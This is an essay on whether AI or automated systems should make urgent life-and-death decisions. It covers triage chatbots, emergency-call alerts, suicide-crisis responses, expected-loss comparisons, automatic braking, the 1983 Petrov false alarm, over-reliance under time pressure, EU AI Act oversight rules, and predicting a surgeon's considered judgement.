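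*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) compared the urgency levels that nurses and two chatbots gave to about 1,500 patients, using physicians' ratings as the standard. The nurses matched the physicians in 53.1 per cent of cases, ChatGPT 4o in 76.1 per cent and Grok 3 in 47.0 per cent. If the physicians' ratings were right, a chatbot could triage better or worse than a hospital's nurses, depending on which one the hospital bought.

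Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, is more sceptical. He writes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that clinicians currently have the advantage over programs in real-world triage, and that programs for patients must prove themselves there. Tests on written cases can show that a program lacks knowledge or judgement that an emergency requires, but not that it would help in a real one, because that also depends on what people tell it and whether they act on its answer.

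### Alerts during real emergency calls

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes an older trial in Copenhagen of a program that listened to live emergency calls and estimated every second how likely it was that someone's heart had stopped. When someone's heart has stopped, the dispatcher who answers the call, usually a nurse, has to recognise it quickly, send help and tell the caller how to do chest compressions.

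Over 16 months, the program processed 169,049 calls, of which about one in 150 concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest. It detected 85.0 per cent of these arrests, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent. But it raised the alarm in 2.6 per cent of the other calls, compared with 0.4 per cent for the dispatchers. Because nearly all calls were about something else, this amounted to more than 4,000 false alarms. Only 18 per cent of the program's alarms concerned a cardiac arrest, compared with 56 per cent of the dispatchers'.

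Blomberg and colleagues tested whether the alarms helped by choosing at random which ones dispatchers would see. The final comparison covered 654 arrests that the program had detected. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of them when they saw the alarm and 90.5 per cent when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.15). They took an average of 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the alarm appeared about 20 seconds before they did.

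If the dispatchers had acted on every alarm, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 per cent, or about 28 for each additional arrest. The dispatchers may have learned to distrust the alarms, since more than four in five were false.

The program only advised dispatchers, and it did little good because they often didn't follow its advice. Sending ambulances automatically might have done more, but Blomberg and colleagues did not test this, and an ambulance sent to a false alarm cannot respond to another call. The dispatchers relied on the program too little, whereas the usual worry about advice under time pressure is over-reliance.

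The trial is evidence against the claim that machines always do worse than people when time is short and callers are upset. Just over half of the callers in the final comparison were relatives of the patient. The program analyzed the same conversations the dispatchers heard and detected more of the cardiac arrests. But its task was much narrower, because the dispatchers also had to calm the callers and guide them through chest compressions.

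Researchers have since studied other emergencies and newer methods. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, evaluated a stroke-recognition program on past Norwegian calls. *DispatchMAS* (2026) used language models to play both the caller and the dispatcher, and four physicians assessed 100 of the simulated calls. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed research from around the world and still called for tests in live services before routine use. Past calls and simulations can show whether a program recognises an emergency, but not whether a dispatcher will act on its alarm, which is what went wrong in Copenhagen.

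### When frightened people leave things out

Alfsen, Møller and colleagues (2015), in *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls*, list factors that earlier studies found to affect whether dispatchers recognise a cardiac arrest. These include the caller's emotional state, how the caller describes signs of life, and agonal breathing, the gasps that can continue after the heart has stopped.

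A man finds his wife on the kitchen floor, and the dispatcher asks whether she is breathing. He hears a gasp and says yes. A program that accepts his answer will wrongly conclude that her heart is beating, however much computing power it has. A good dispatcher asks him to say "now" each time she takes a breath, and the long silences reveal that she is not breathing normally. A program could learn to do the same, but a test that gives it a complete description of the patient will not show whether it would.

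Ramaswamy and colleagues believe that their tidy descriptions made the test easier than real use, citing a study by Bean and colleagues as evidence that people leave out symptoms and misapply even correct advice. In the cases with one right answer, ChatGPT Health was right 77.9 per cent of the time when it had examination findings and test results, and 54.6 per cent when it had only symptoms and history. But the extra findings did not help with the emergencies, so a program may misjudge a case even when it has all the facts it needs. ChatGPT Health missed 56.2 per cent of emergencies with the findings and 46.9 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

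People under strain may also repeat what others have told them. In cases where the physicians accepted two levels of urgency, ChatGPT Health's advice shifted 13.3 per cent of the time when the patient added a misleading remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", compared with 3.3 per cent without one. Nearly all the shifted advice was still acceptable. Such remarks had no detectable effect on OpenEvidence, so programs can apparently avoid this weakness.

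Poor information is a problem for people as well. A nurse on the phone would also have to rely on the frightened husband, but a paramedic in the kitchen could feel for a pulse. Poor information from distressed users is therefore a strong objection to a chatbot when the alternative is someone at the bedside, but a much weaker one when the alternative is a person on the phone.

### Conversations with people in suicidal crisis

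People in a suicidal crisis may turn to a chatbot when they have nobody else to talk to. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts, each in 16 versions. The chatbot was supposed to display a banner with a link to the American 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, but the banner appeared for only four of the 14.

One young man had a specific method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 versions when he described only his symptoms and history, but in none when the description also included normal blood test results, although those results did not make him any safer. ChatGPT Health still told him to see someone within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians had accepted as one of two right answers. The banner also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for those who had, although having a method usually means greater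 danger.

*Between Help and Harm* (2025) collected more than 2,000 messages from existing datasets and assessed how five language models responded to mental health crises. Inappropriate or harmful responses were especially common to messages about self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models and scored each reply against clinicians' weighted criteria. The median model scored 71.4 per cent and the best 88.4 per cent, while reference replies from clinicians scored 98.7 per cent. In 35.3 per cent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still left out at least one step that clinicians wanted it to take to connect the person with help.

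These results partly support DeVita's criticism of chatbots, since failures are evidently more than rare accidents. But a model that meets most of the clinicians' criteria can clearly respond to much of what matters, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that machines cannot do so at all. The reference replies are also a demanding standard, since someone in crisis at 3 a.m. may otherwise have only a frightened friend to talk to, or nobody.

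Signs of danger can also build up over a conversation. A woman might first mention that she has lost her job, ask ten messages later who could take her dog, and finally thank the chatbot for having been kind. None of these messages is alarming on its own, so a program that checks each one separately would miss the danger. In *DistressBench*, models scored 68.5 per cent in conversations with several messages and 74.2 per cent in those with one.

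*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes Wei and colleagues' simulations of 15-turn conversations containing culturally specific signs of suicidal intent. Only 5.6 per cent of GPT-4o mini's replies and 8.3 per cent of GPT-4o's referred to the risk. GPT-5 did much better, at 41.7 per cent, but most of its replies still did not mention the risk. It is hard to tell how much conversation length itself matters, because the longer conversations may also have contained subtler signs. The paper notes that earlier studies did not isolate the effect of spreading the same signs over an otherwise identical conversation.

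Researchers also seem to disagree about whether a chatbot should keep such a person talking. Judd, Vaz and Paeth (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that the language model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of suicide risk accumulated. They consider this a failure, because the person may feel abandoned and stop looking for help. Yet *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* mentions a study in which 14 per cent of replies encouraged the user to keep talking to the chatbot, and seems to treat this as a fault.

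Ending a conversation with a person in crisis and continuing it may both be faults, depending on what else the chatbot does. A helpline volunteer stays on the line while trying to get a friend or an ambulance to the caller. A chatbot that gives a phone number and ends the conversation leaves the person alone, while one that just keeps chatting may delay the help they need. Researchers cannot tell which mistake does more harm by scoring written replies. They would need to follow real users and find out what happened to them.

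## When the objection applies

Some programs have done better than physicians at triage, and others have missed half of the emergencies in a written test, so it makes little sense to accept or reject the objection for all machines at once. Whether it holds for a particular urgent decision depends mostly on six questions:

1. How well would the available person decide in the time there is?
2. Did people settle the rule for such cases beforehand, when they were calm?
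3. Does the case resemble those the system learned from?
4. Do the relevant facts reach the system in time?
5. What does waiting cost, and can anyone undo the act afterwards?
6. Can a person check the result before it takes effect?

Average human performance is a poor guide here because people differ so much. A fire commander who has seen hundreds of similar fires and quickly learned how each turned out meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition. A second-year resident treating victims of a pileup for the first time doesn't meet them. If she is the only doctor on duty, the machine only has to make better decisions than she would.

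A rule settled beforehand helps only if it covers the case. A hospital can decide in March how much a casualty's age should count, and its staff or its program can apply that rule after a pileup in November. But suppose one of the injured is a nurse who could help with the others if someone treated her first. If nobody thought of this in March, the staff have to decide on the spot, and the program may not detect that a decision is needed.

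Bhatt and Sargeant (2024) propose in *When Should Algorithms Resign?* that organisations decide in advance when to withdraw a program and leave the decision to people. An organisation might withdraw it when a case is unlike those the program learned from or when its estimate is very uncertain. Bhatt and Sargeant would also let this depend on the user, since a junior doctor may benefit more from advice than a senior one.

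Handing unfamiliar cases to a person is harder in an emergency. A program can fail to detect that a case is unfamiliar and give a wrong answer with high confidence. Somebody also has to be ready to take over. If the program uses three of the surgeon's four minutes before it hands over the case, he has one minute to decide an unusually hard case.

Reversibility matters because a mistake that can be undone usually does less harm. A dispatcher can call back an ambulance sent by mistake, but an amputation is permanent. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, for example when a doctor delays treating a stroke while the patient's brain cells die.

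### Comparing expected losses

A single formula brings most of these questions together. Let *L* be the loss if the decision is wrong, *m* the probability that the machine gets it wrong, and *h*(*t*) the probability that the person gets it wrong after *t* minutes. Let *D*(*t*) be the harm that waiting *t* minutes does even if the decision is then right. A hospital should automate the decision only if

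*m* × *L* < the lowest value, over all possible waiting times *t*, of *h*(*t*) × *L* + *D*(*t*).

The left side is the machine's expected loss, which is its average loss over many such cases. The right side is the expected loss of a person who waits for the best length of time. Comparing the machine with a well-rested surgeon leaves out *D*(*t*), and comparing it with a surgeon's first guess ignores that he could take a little longer.

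In the table, the numbers are invented and a wrong decision costs 100.

| Who decides, and when | Chance of error | Expected loss from errors | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, at once | 8% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Person, after one minute | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Person, after ten minutes | 6% | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The machine should decide. The person makes fewer mistakes than the machine if she takes ten minutes, but the delay does more harm than her extra accuracy prevents. If an unfamiliar case raises the machine's error rate to 20 per cent, its expected loss is 20 and the person should take her ten minutes. Even her answer after one minute would be better than the machine's.

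Higher stakes favour the person only if waiting still does little harm. Suppose a wrong decision causes a loss of 1,000 and ten minutes' delay still causes a loss of 5. The machine's expected loss is then 80 and the person's is 65, so she should decide. But if the patient is bleeding and the loss from delay also rises tenfold, to 50, her expected loss is 110 and the machine, still at 80, is better again.

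In practice, familiar and unfamiliar cases arrive mixed together. If a quarter of them are unfamiliar and nobody can tell which, the machine's average expected loss is 11, the same as the person's. If only a tenth are unfamiliar, it is 9.2. In that case, the average would fall to 8.3 if the machine left all the unfamiliar cases to the person, and to 8.75 if it left half of them. These figures assume that the person does as well in unfamiliar cases as in familiar ones. This favors the person, because human experts also do worse in unfamiliar situations.

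### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares a machine alone with a person alone. A person who gets the machine's advice may do better than either, or may copy its mistakes. The machine could also wait, perhaps for a blood test result, and its chance of error would then depend on time as well.

A single value for *L* treats missed emergencies and false alarms as equally bad, but giving each its own loss corrects this. Averages also hide who suffers, which is harder to fix. An error rate of 8 per cent could mean 5 per cent for four-fifths of patients and 20 per cent for the rest, who perhaps speak little English. The formula would then favour the machine overall, although those remaining patients would be better off with the person.

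Hospitals also rarely know the error rates precisely. If a machine makes 8 mistakes in 100 test cases, its true error rate could plausibly be from about 4 to 15 per cent. The machine in the example has to stay below 11 per cent, so 100 cases would be too few to tell whether it does. With 80 mistakes in 1,000 cases, the range would narrow to roughly 6 to 10 per cent, which is below the limit.

Many hospitals may run the same program, so a single flaw could affect all of them on the same night, whereas a hundred tired surgeons will rarely make the same mistake at once. The expected loss may be equal, but a health service can cope more easily with a few mistakes every night than with hundreds in a single night.

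Finally, *m* and *h*(*t*) are undefined until someone specifies what counts as a mistake, which is difficult when two patients have equal medical claims to a kidney. Some people also believe that a human should make every decision about life and death, even if more patients die as a result. Error rates can't refute that belief because it doesn't depend on reliability.

### Braking for a child

Many cars have automatic emergency braking, which uses a camera, radar or both to estimate when the car will hit something and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't reacted in time. Few people object to this, even though it is an automated decision about life and death.

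Suppose a child steps into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. A driver who needs a second and a half to react travels almost 21 metres before touching the brake, so the car hits the child at full speed. If a system reacts in 0.3 seconds instead, the car travels about four metres before braking and another 14 metres under hard braking, so it stops two metres short of the child.

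The objection fails here because the driver can't respond well in the time available, and the child would die if the car waited for him. Braking unnecessarily usually only startles the driver, although a car close behind may run into him. Nobody could check the car's decision or make a better one in time. The decision also requires little moral judgement. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) reports the philosopher Rebecca Davnall's argument that braking hard is always safer than swerving if the car is working normally and cannot avoid a crash.

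The objection can still hold for a particular car on a particular road. In 2016, a man became the first person to die in a self-driving car when his Tesla drove into a white truck that its sensors had not properly distinguished from the bright sky. Fast reactions don't help if the system fails to detect a hazard, and an attentive driver might well have seen the truck.

### Choosing the rule in advance

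Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen wrote in 2009 that driverless systems put machines in the position of making "split-second decisions" about life and death. In 2016, Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued that this description is misleading for programmed crashes. A car carries out its response in a fraction of a second, but people choose that response long before, when they program the car. They can consult lawyers, study accident statistics and listen to objections, none of which a driver can do as his car begins to skid. Nyholm (2018) explains in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* that people have to make this choice because even very safe cars will sometimes crash.

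If Nyholm and Smids are right, people who raise the objection confuse the moment when the machine acts with the moment when somebody decides what it will do. In 1996 the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a similar case, in which someone has to program an ambulance either always to get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if it hits pedestrians on the way, or never to do so. The choice is terrible, but whoever makes it can take months to decide.

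Nyholm and Smids point to two more differences between programming self-driving cars and trolley cases. In trolley cases, everyone knows who will die, whereas programmers have to weigh risks they can only estimate. Philosophy teachers also tell students to ignore legal responsibility, which is impossible after a real crash. Planning ahead ought to make responsibility clearer, since somebody approved the program when there was time to think, but companies may still dispute who is responsible. Google admitted partial responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus, while Tesla denied any responsibility for the crash with the white truck.

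A calm decision can still be a poor one. Nyholm describes surveys in which people wanted other people's cars to minimise total harm but wanted their own car to protect whoever was in it. They favoured themselves even though they were in no danger when they answered. The philosopher John Harris objects to basing life-and-death rules on such quick reactions to cartoons, and wants slow legal and moral deliberation instead. A hospital that adopted a triage rule after ten minutes at the end of a long meeting would have avoided deciding in an emergency, but it still wouldn't have considered the rule carefully.

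The argument also works better for programs that follow rules people wrote than for programs that learned from data. An engineer who writes "brake if the car will hit something within one second" has chosen a rule. But if a triage program learned from a million patient records, nobody chose how it would rank a man in motorcycle leathers, and its makers may not find out until it has done so. They chose the records and the tests in advance, but that gives them less control over any particular case than writing a rule would.

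### The kidney at 3 a.m.

A hospital can decide in advance how much urgency, waiting time and expected benefit should count when it allocates a kidney. Blood groups and most other medical facts are in the patients' records, and a program can read them in seconds. The surgeon has no time to read the charts, so a program seems to have a clear advantage.

But the records may be out of date. One candidate may have developed a fever that evening, and another may be at a wedding 500 kilometres away. A nurse can find this out by phone, but the program can't take it into account until someone enters it.

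Surgeons can usually keep a donated kidney in cold storage for many hours. It becomes less likely to work the longer it is stored, but ten more minutes should do little harm. If the surgeon has only a few minutes to decide, the deadline may come from how the people who offer and transport the organ arrange their work, and they could perhaps arrange it differently. Giving the surgeon ten minutes and the charts might reduce his errors so much that there would be little reason to automate the choice.

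A hospital could also automate only the part that people can still undo. A program could pick a candidate and have the staff call her in immediately. While the candidate travelled, the surgeon could review the choice with the charts open and perhaps a colleague on the phone, and a second candidate could come in as a reserve. Sending the first candidate home would be a bitter disappointment, but it would do far less harm than giving the kidney to the wrong person. The objection therefore has little force against letting a program decide whom to call in, but much more against letting the operation start before anyone has reviewed that choice.

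### The missile warning of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow that monitored early-warning satellites. The system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were especially tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. Petrov's job was to pass a warning up the chain of command, and his leaders would have had only minutes to respond. He correctly reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

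Petrov expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the system was new, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. Even so, he later put the odds that the attack was real at about fifty-fifty.

Nearly all the conditions favoured leaving this decision to a person. The satellites were operating under an unusual combination of sun and cloud, a second source of information was available, and nobody could have undone a nuclear strike. Waiting could also have done harm, but only if the attack was real.

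A calculation with invented numbers shows how unlikely that could be even with a very good warning system. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, and the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. In 100 million nights, it would correctly report 990 attacks and raise almost 100,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be correct, so a machine that launched missiles at every alarm would nearly always start a war by mistake.

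Petrov's story is weaker evidence for human judgement in general. His one good decision doesn't show how often officers in his position would have been right. He later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers, taught to give and obey orders. If one of them had been on duty, he might have reported the warning as a real attack, though the country's leaders might still have doubted it.

The case also shows the limits of rules written in advance. The people who wrote Petrov's instructions were not in a hurry, but following them would have been more dangerous than what he did. A program could have used his reasoning, for instance by treating a report of only five missiles as suspicious until radar confirmed it, but only if someone had thought of that beforehand.

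### Checking a machine's advice in a hurry

Petrov could correct the system because he was willing to disagree with it. People may be less willing to disagree under time pressure, and if so, a human check protects patients least in the most urgent cases.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 316 online volunteers, who played doctors prescribing medicine to sick aliens. The screen showed each alien's symptoms and the rules for treating it, so the volunteers needed logic but no medical knowledge. They earned one point for the best medicine, half a point for a correct but inferior one, and nothing for a wrong one. Some volunteers saw two timers, one for the whole 20-minute session and one that allowed 60 seconds per alien and turned red when they ran over.

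Some volunteers had no help, while others got advice from a simulated AI that would have averaged 0.70 points on its own. The advice appeared either with the puzzle or after the volunteer had given a first answer. Swaroop and colleagues measured over-reliance by how often volunteers gave the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or inferior.

| Help | Average score, no timers | Average score, timers | Over-reliance, no timers | Over-reliance, timers |
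|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% |

When the advice came with the puzzle, time pressure raised over-reliance from 41 to 59 per cent, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008). Yet hurried people still scored far better with the advice than without it, and slightly better than the AI would have alone. They copied more of its mistakes, but its good advice helped them more than its mistakes hurt them. A hospital that removed the advice to prevent over-reliance might therefore make worse decisions.

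The volunteers differed in ways these averages don't show. Swaroop and colleagues split them by how often they copied bad advice. Under time pressure, only the half who copied it less often scored reliably better than the AI alone. People who copied a lot in the first ten minutes also tended to do so in the next ten. A hospital could use a few practice cases to find out which of its staff are likely to catch a program's mistakes.

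Volunteers under time pressure copied fewer of the machine's mistakes when asked to answer before seeing its advice, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. In an exploratory analysis, answering first raised scores on hard puzzles from 0.55 to 0.70 among volunteers who often copied the advice. The other volunteers did about equally well either way. Someone who tends to agree with the machine might therefore do better in a difficult case by choosing before seeing its advice, if time allows.

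An earlier experiment with 159 people gave less clear results. Each person worked both with and without timers, and over-reliance rose only from 51 to 56 per cent, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13). People who had worked with timers kept working quickly after the timers were gone, which may have hidden the effect. If hospital staff behave the same way, habits they pick up on a frantic night could carry over to later shifts, even when there is less pressure.

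Time pressure does not always make people trust a machine more. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues, in which people received advice only after giving a first answer. Giving them less time to study the problem did not consistently increase their reliance on the advice, and giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it. People in a hurry may stick with whatever answer comes to them first, whether it is the machine's or their own. This would fit both sets of results, as well as work by Rastogi and colleagues, cited by Swaroop and colleagues, in which more time made people less attached to the AI's recommendation.

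None of the volunteers in the alien experiments was a doctor treating a dying patient. The experiments are also a few years old. Their age matters little for the AI's accuracy, which was fixed by design, but people's trust in AI may have changed since then.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies many emergency programs as high-risk, so companies may sell them only if they meet strict requirements. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk programs include those that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical help, or decide which calls or emergency patients come first. A chatbot that judges how urgently people need a mental health crisis service is also high-risk.

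Programs that give advice fall into the same category as programs that make decisions. In the Commission's view, human involvement doesn't change a program's purpose, so a company can't avoid the rules by requiring a person to approve each result. A program that monitors calls and alerts the dispatcher to signs of a life-threatening emergency, similar to the one in Copenhagen, is high-risk even though the dispatcher decides. This is stricter than a test based only on whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision.

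A program that transcribes a panicked caller's words and picks out keywords falls outside the category, because it does not judge how serious the call is. That distinction may be harder to maintain in an actual emergency, because if the program leaves out "not breathing", the dispatcher may misjudge the call as badly as if it had given her the wrong priority.

The European Commission exempts some programs that only prepare information, such as one that shows rescuers casualties' locations and body temperatures without ranking the casualties. But it would not let a company avoid the rules by splitting a program into parts. Jiang and Tang's proposal might work in a hospital as two programs, one that removes the panic from callers' messages and another that ranks the patients. The Commission would assess the two together.

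Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the danger of over-relying on it, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. But the article sets no minimum time for this. A nurse who has an override button but only four seconds to use it may hardly ever reject the system's ranking. To make the oversight effective, her hospital would have to give her enough time to disagree, or let the system act first only where she can still correct it.

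Companies don't have to meet these requirements yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses the Act lists individually, which include emergency calls and triage. The date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028. A triage program that also makes diagnoses may count as a medical device, so the later date could apply to some of the programs that make the hardest judgements.

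The Act covers systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate rule applies to systems meant for public authorities. A private hospital that starts using a triage program in November 2027 and never has it significantly redesigned might therefore never have to meet the oversight requirement.

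## What considered judgement is and how a machine could predict it

If the surgeon makes a mistake whenever he picks a patient he wouldn't pick on reflection, a program could help him by predicting his considered judgement. But "on reflection" can mean several things, and his judgement is much easier to predict under some of these meanings than under others.

### Rawls's filter and Firth's observer

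In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) defines considered judgements as those in which we are most likely to exercise our moral capacities without distortion. He sets aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He also requires that the person have the ability, opportunity and desire to judge correctly. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* adds tiredness and intoxication to the sources of distortion. The surgeon at 3 a.m. is tired, and he lacks the opportunity to judge correctly because he has no time to read the charts.

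Rawls had set stricter conditions in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). The judge must have looked carefully into the facts, heard everyone concerned and feel certain of the verdict. Competent judges must generally agree about similar cases, and continue to agree at other times. The case must also be real, and preferably not especially hard.

Few judgements about who should get a kidney would meet Rawls's earlier definition. If a third of surgeons chose patient A, a third chose patient B and the rest couldn't say, none of their answers would count. The definition's ban on hypothetical cases would also rule out Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's proposed method, which depends on imaginary patients. Rawls's later definition drops that ban but still requires confidence, a requirement that some philosophers reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*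 gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who is also slightly inclined towards equality. If he discards every judgement he is unsure of, he loses the ones that might have corrected his views.

Rawls selects from judgements that people have made, while the philosopher Roderick Firth imagined a perfect judge. In the early 1950s, Firth proposed that a moral statement is a statement about how an ideal observer would react. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes this observer as a person who knows every non-moral fact, can picture them all at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal human being. Critics objected that nobody fits this description. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg require only that the observer be informed, rational and impartial, and they treat the observer's verdict as evidence of what is right,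 not as what makes it right.

The surgeon's considered judgement is the choice he would make, with the values he has now, if he knew what he could learn from the charts and his colleagues, were calm and free of influences he would disown, and had thought until more thinking no longer changed his mind. He can be calm and still feel pity for a patient, provided he wouldn't disown the pity. This definition falls between the two ideas above. He may never actually make the judgement, so Rawls's filter could not select it from his past judgements, but the definition doesn't require him to be omniscient.

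That leaves open how far reflection may change the surgeon's judgements. Rawls accepted that even judgements made in good conditions contain irregularities. People reach what he called reflective equilibrium by adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree. In the narrow version, the surgeon only corrects inconsistencies. He notices, for example, that he usually counts the years of life a transplant would add but forgot to in one case. In the wide version, which Rawls doubted anyone could ever complete, the surgeon considers every serious rival view and might come to believe that counting life-years at all is unfair to the old. A program that has learned from his answers could plausibly predict the corrections, but to predict the change of principle it would have to predict how he would respond to arguments he has never heard.

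### Four things a program might aim at

At 3 a.m. the surgeon says B. A program might predict his answer from the hour and from which patients he likes, but the prediction wouldn't help him, because he already knows what he is inclined to say.

If researchers showed him the same two charts without names on twenty ordinary afternoons, he might choose A thirteen times. A would then be his usual answer, free of the grogginess but not of the mistakes he makes every day. If he wrongly believes that transplants nearly always fail in former heavy drinkers, he will pass over those patients on calm afternoons too, and a program that learns from his answers will do the same.

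He might therefore answer differently than usual if he were calm and informed. Researchers can partly test the program's predictions of those answers by giving him the true figures and a free afternoon to judge a few dozen cases, but they can't be sure they have removed every bias.

A person can be calm and informed and still be morally wrong, as many defenders of slavery were. A survey or program therefore can't establish what is right merely by finding out what somebody would say, although Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the answer of someone well placed to judge is some evidence of it.

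The difference between raw and corrected judgements has been compared to the one linguists draw between what speakers know of their language and what they happen to say. A tired speaker may say "the patients is waiting" and correct himself as soon as he hears a recording. His slip doesn't show that he has an unusual grammar. Rawls also compares the sense of justice to the sense of what is grammatical. The comparison probably makes morality look more orderly than it is, because native speakers agree about most such sentences, whereas people disagree about whether having children should improve a patient's chance of getting a kidney.

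### Corrections that people already accept

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that the surgeon should care what he would say in other circumstances because correcting his choice in this way applies standards he already accepts. Most people, including many who deny that morality is objective, agree that moral judgements shouldn't rest on ignorance, forgetfulness, confusion, excessive emotion or bias. They accuse their opponents of these faults, even when they overlook the same faults in themselves.

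*Folk Thinking, Fast and Slow* provides some support. In its 13 studies, 3,066 participants rated the reasoning of characters who had thought either quickly and intuitively or slowly and deliberately. Even under time pressure, participants considered the slow thinkers smarter and more trustworthy. The surgeon might therefore agree, even at 3 a.m., that he would judge better after more thought. But participants preferred the slow thinkers regardless of how often those thinkers had been right, so some may have been impressed by the appearance of careful thought.

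The claim is also stronger for some faults than for others. Hardly anyone would stand by a choice that came from misreading a chart. Emotion is harder to classify because people disagree about how much is too much. The surgeon would probably disown his liking for patient B. But a father who gave a kidney to his daughter when a stranger needed it more would not disown his love for her, and might be insulted to hear it called a bias. A program that removed the influence of every strong feeling would be applying its designer's standards, so the person whose judgement it predicts has to say which influences to remove.

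Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's idea of predicting corrected judgements comes from an argument about capital punishment. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), Thurgood Marshall of the US Supreme Court observed that most Americans lacked the facts they needed to judge the death penalty. He concluded that if they were better informed, they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable", a claim now known as the Marshall hypothesis. Although it concerns what people would think, researchers can test it by giving people the facts and asking for their opinion. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar confirmed it in 1976, but one study is weak evidence for a claim about a whole country.

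Even a successful test of this kind shows less about individuals than about groups. Suppose researchers randomly divide 1,000 people into two halves and give only one half the relevant facts. If 60 per cent of the uninformed half and 45 per cent of the informed half support the death penalty, the facts lowered support by about 15 percentage points. That drop could occur because 15 people in every 100 would switch from support to opposition, or because 25 would do so while 10 would switch the other way. Someone who thinks that murderers deserve to die may not care whether executions deter anyone, and so may not change their view.

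A legislator may need only a group's total, but the surgeon's program has to predict one man's judgement. It therefore needs his own answers from before and after he learns the facts, or at least a good reason to think he would react as others did.

### From a survey to a model of one surgeon

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg considered having a program learn what matters from people's judgements. Perhaps 1,000 people would each describe 100 moral problems in their own words and judge 100 problems that others had written. The program would start with no information about which words were relevant, so it would have to analyse even the difference between "a" and "the". This would take a vast amount of data, and the program might not produce reasons a patient could understand. Language models have since reduced the need for new data, because they have already learned a great deal about words from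 other text, but it can still be hard to establish why they give a particular answer.

Researchers begin by asking the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of a patient should influence who gets a kidney and which should not. The features people reject matter too, because they show which influences people themselves regard as biases.

The researchers then edit the answers. If one participant writes "kids", another "family" and a third "people who depend on her", someone has to decide whether these answers mean the same thing. Participants spend only a few minutes on the survey and may overlook some features, so the researchers also add ones that philosophers have proposed.

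Since editing could introduce the researchers' own views, they show the new list to other people and ask what to add or remove, more than once if necessary. The researchers end up with features that people consider relevant, features they consider irrelevant, and features they disagree about.

By 2021 the team had preliminary results from such surveys. Most participants thought, for instance, that smoking and drug or alcohol abuse should count, whether before or after the diagnosis. But some features may only be proxies for others. People who favour a younger patient may care only about how long she will live with the new kidney. To find out, researchers have to vary age and life expectancy separately.

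People seem to be better at naming relevant features than at saying how much each should count. The researchers therefore describe two patients, each favoured by some features, and ask who should get the kidney. With three features, there are three possible conflicts, since any one can oppose the other two. With ten there are 511, and with twenty more than half a million, without counting variations in the size of the differences. Nobody could answer so many questions, so the researchers must choose the most informative ones. Participants who see no significant difference can flip a coin. These hesitant answers, which Rawls would discard, help show how large a difference has to be before someone cares about it.

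Finally, a program fits a model to each person's choices and tests it on choices that were not used to fit it. In 2021 the team had begun to collect choices on a website. They still hoped to build the individual models and planned to survey doctors and administrators.

### A worked example

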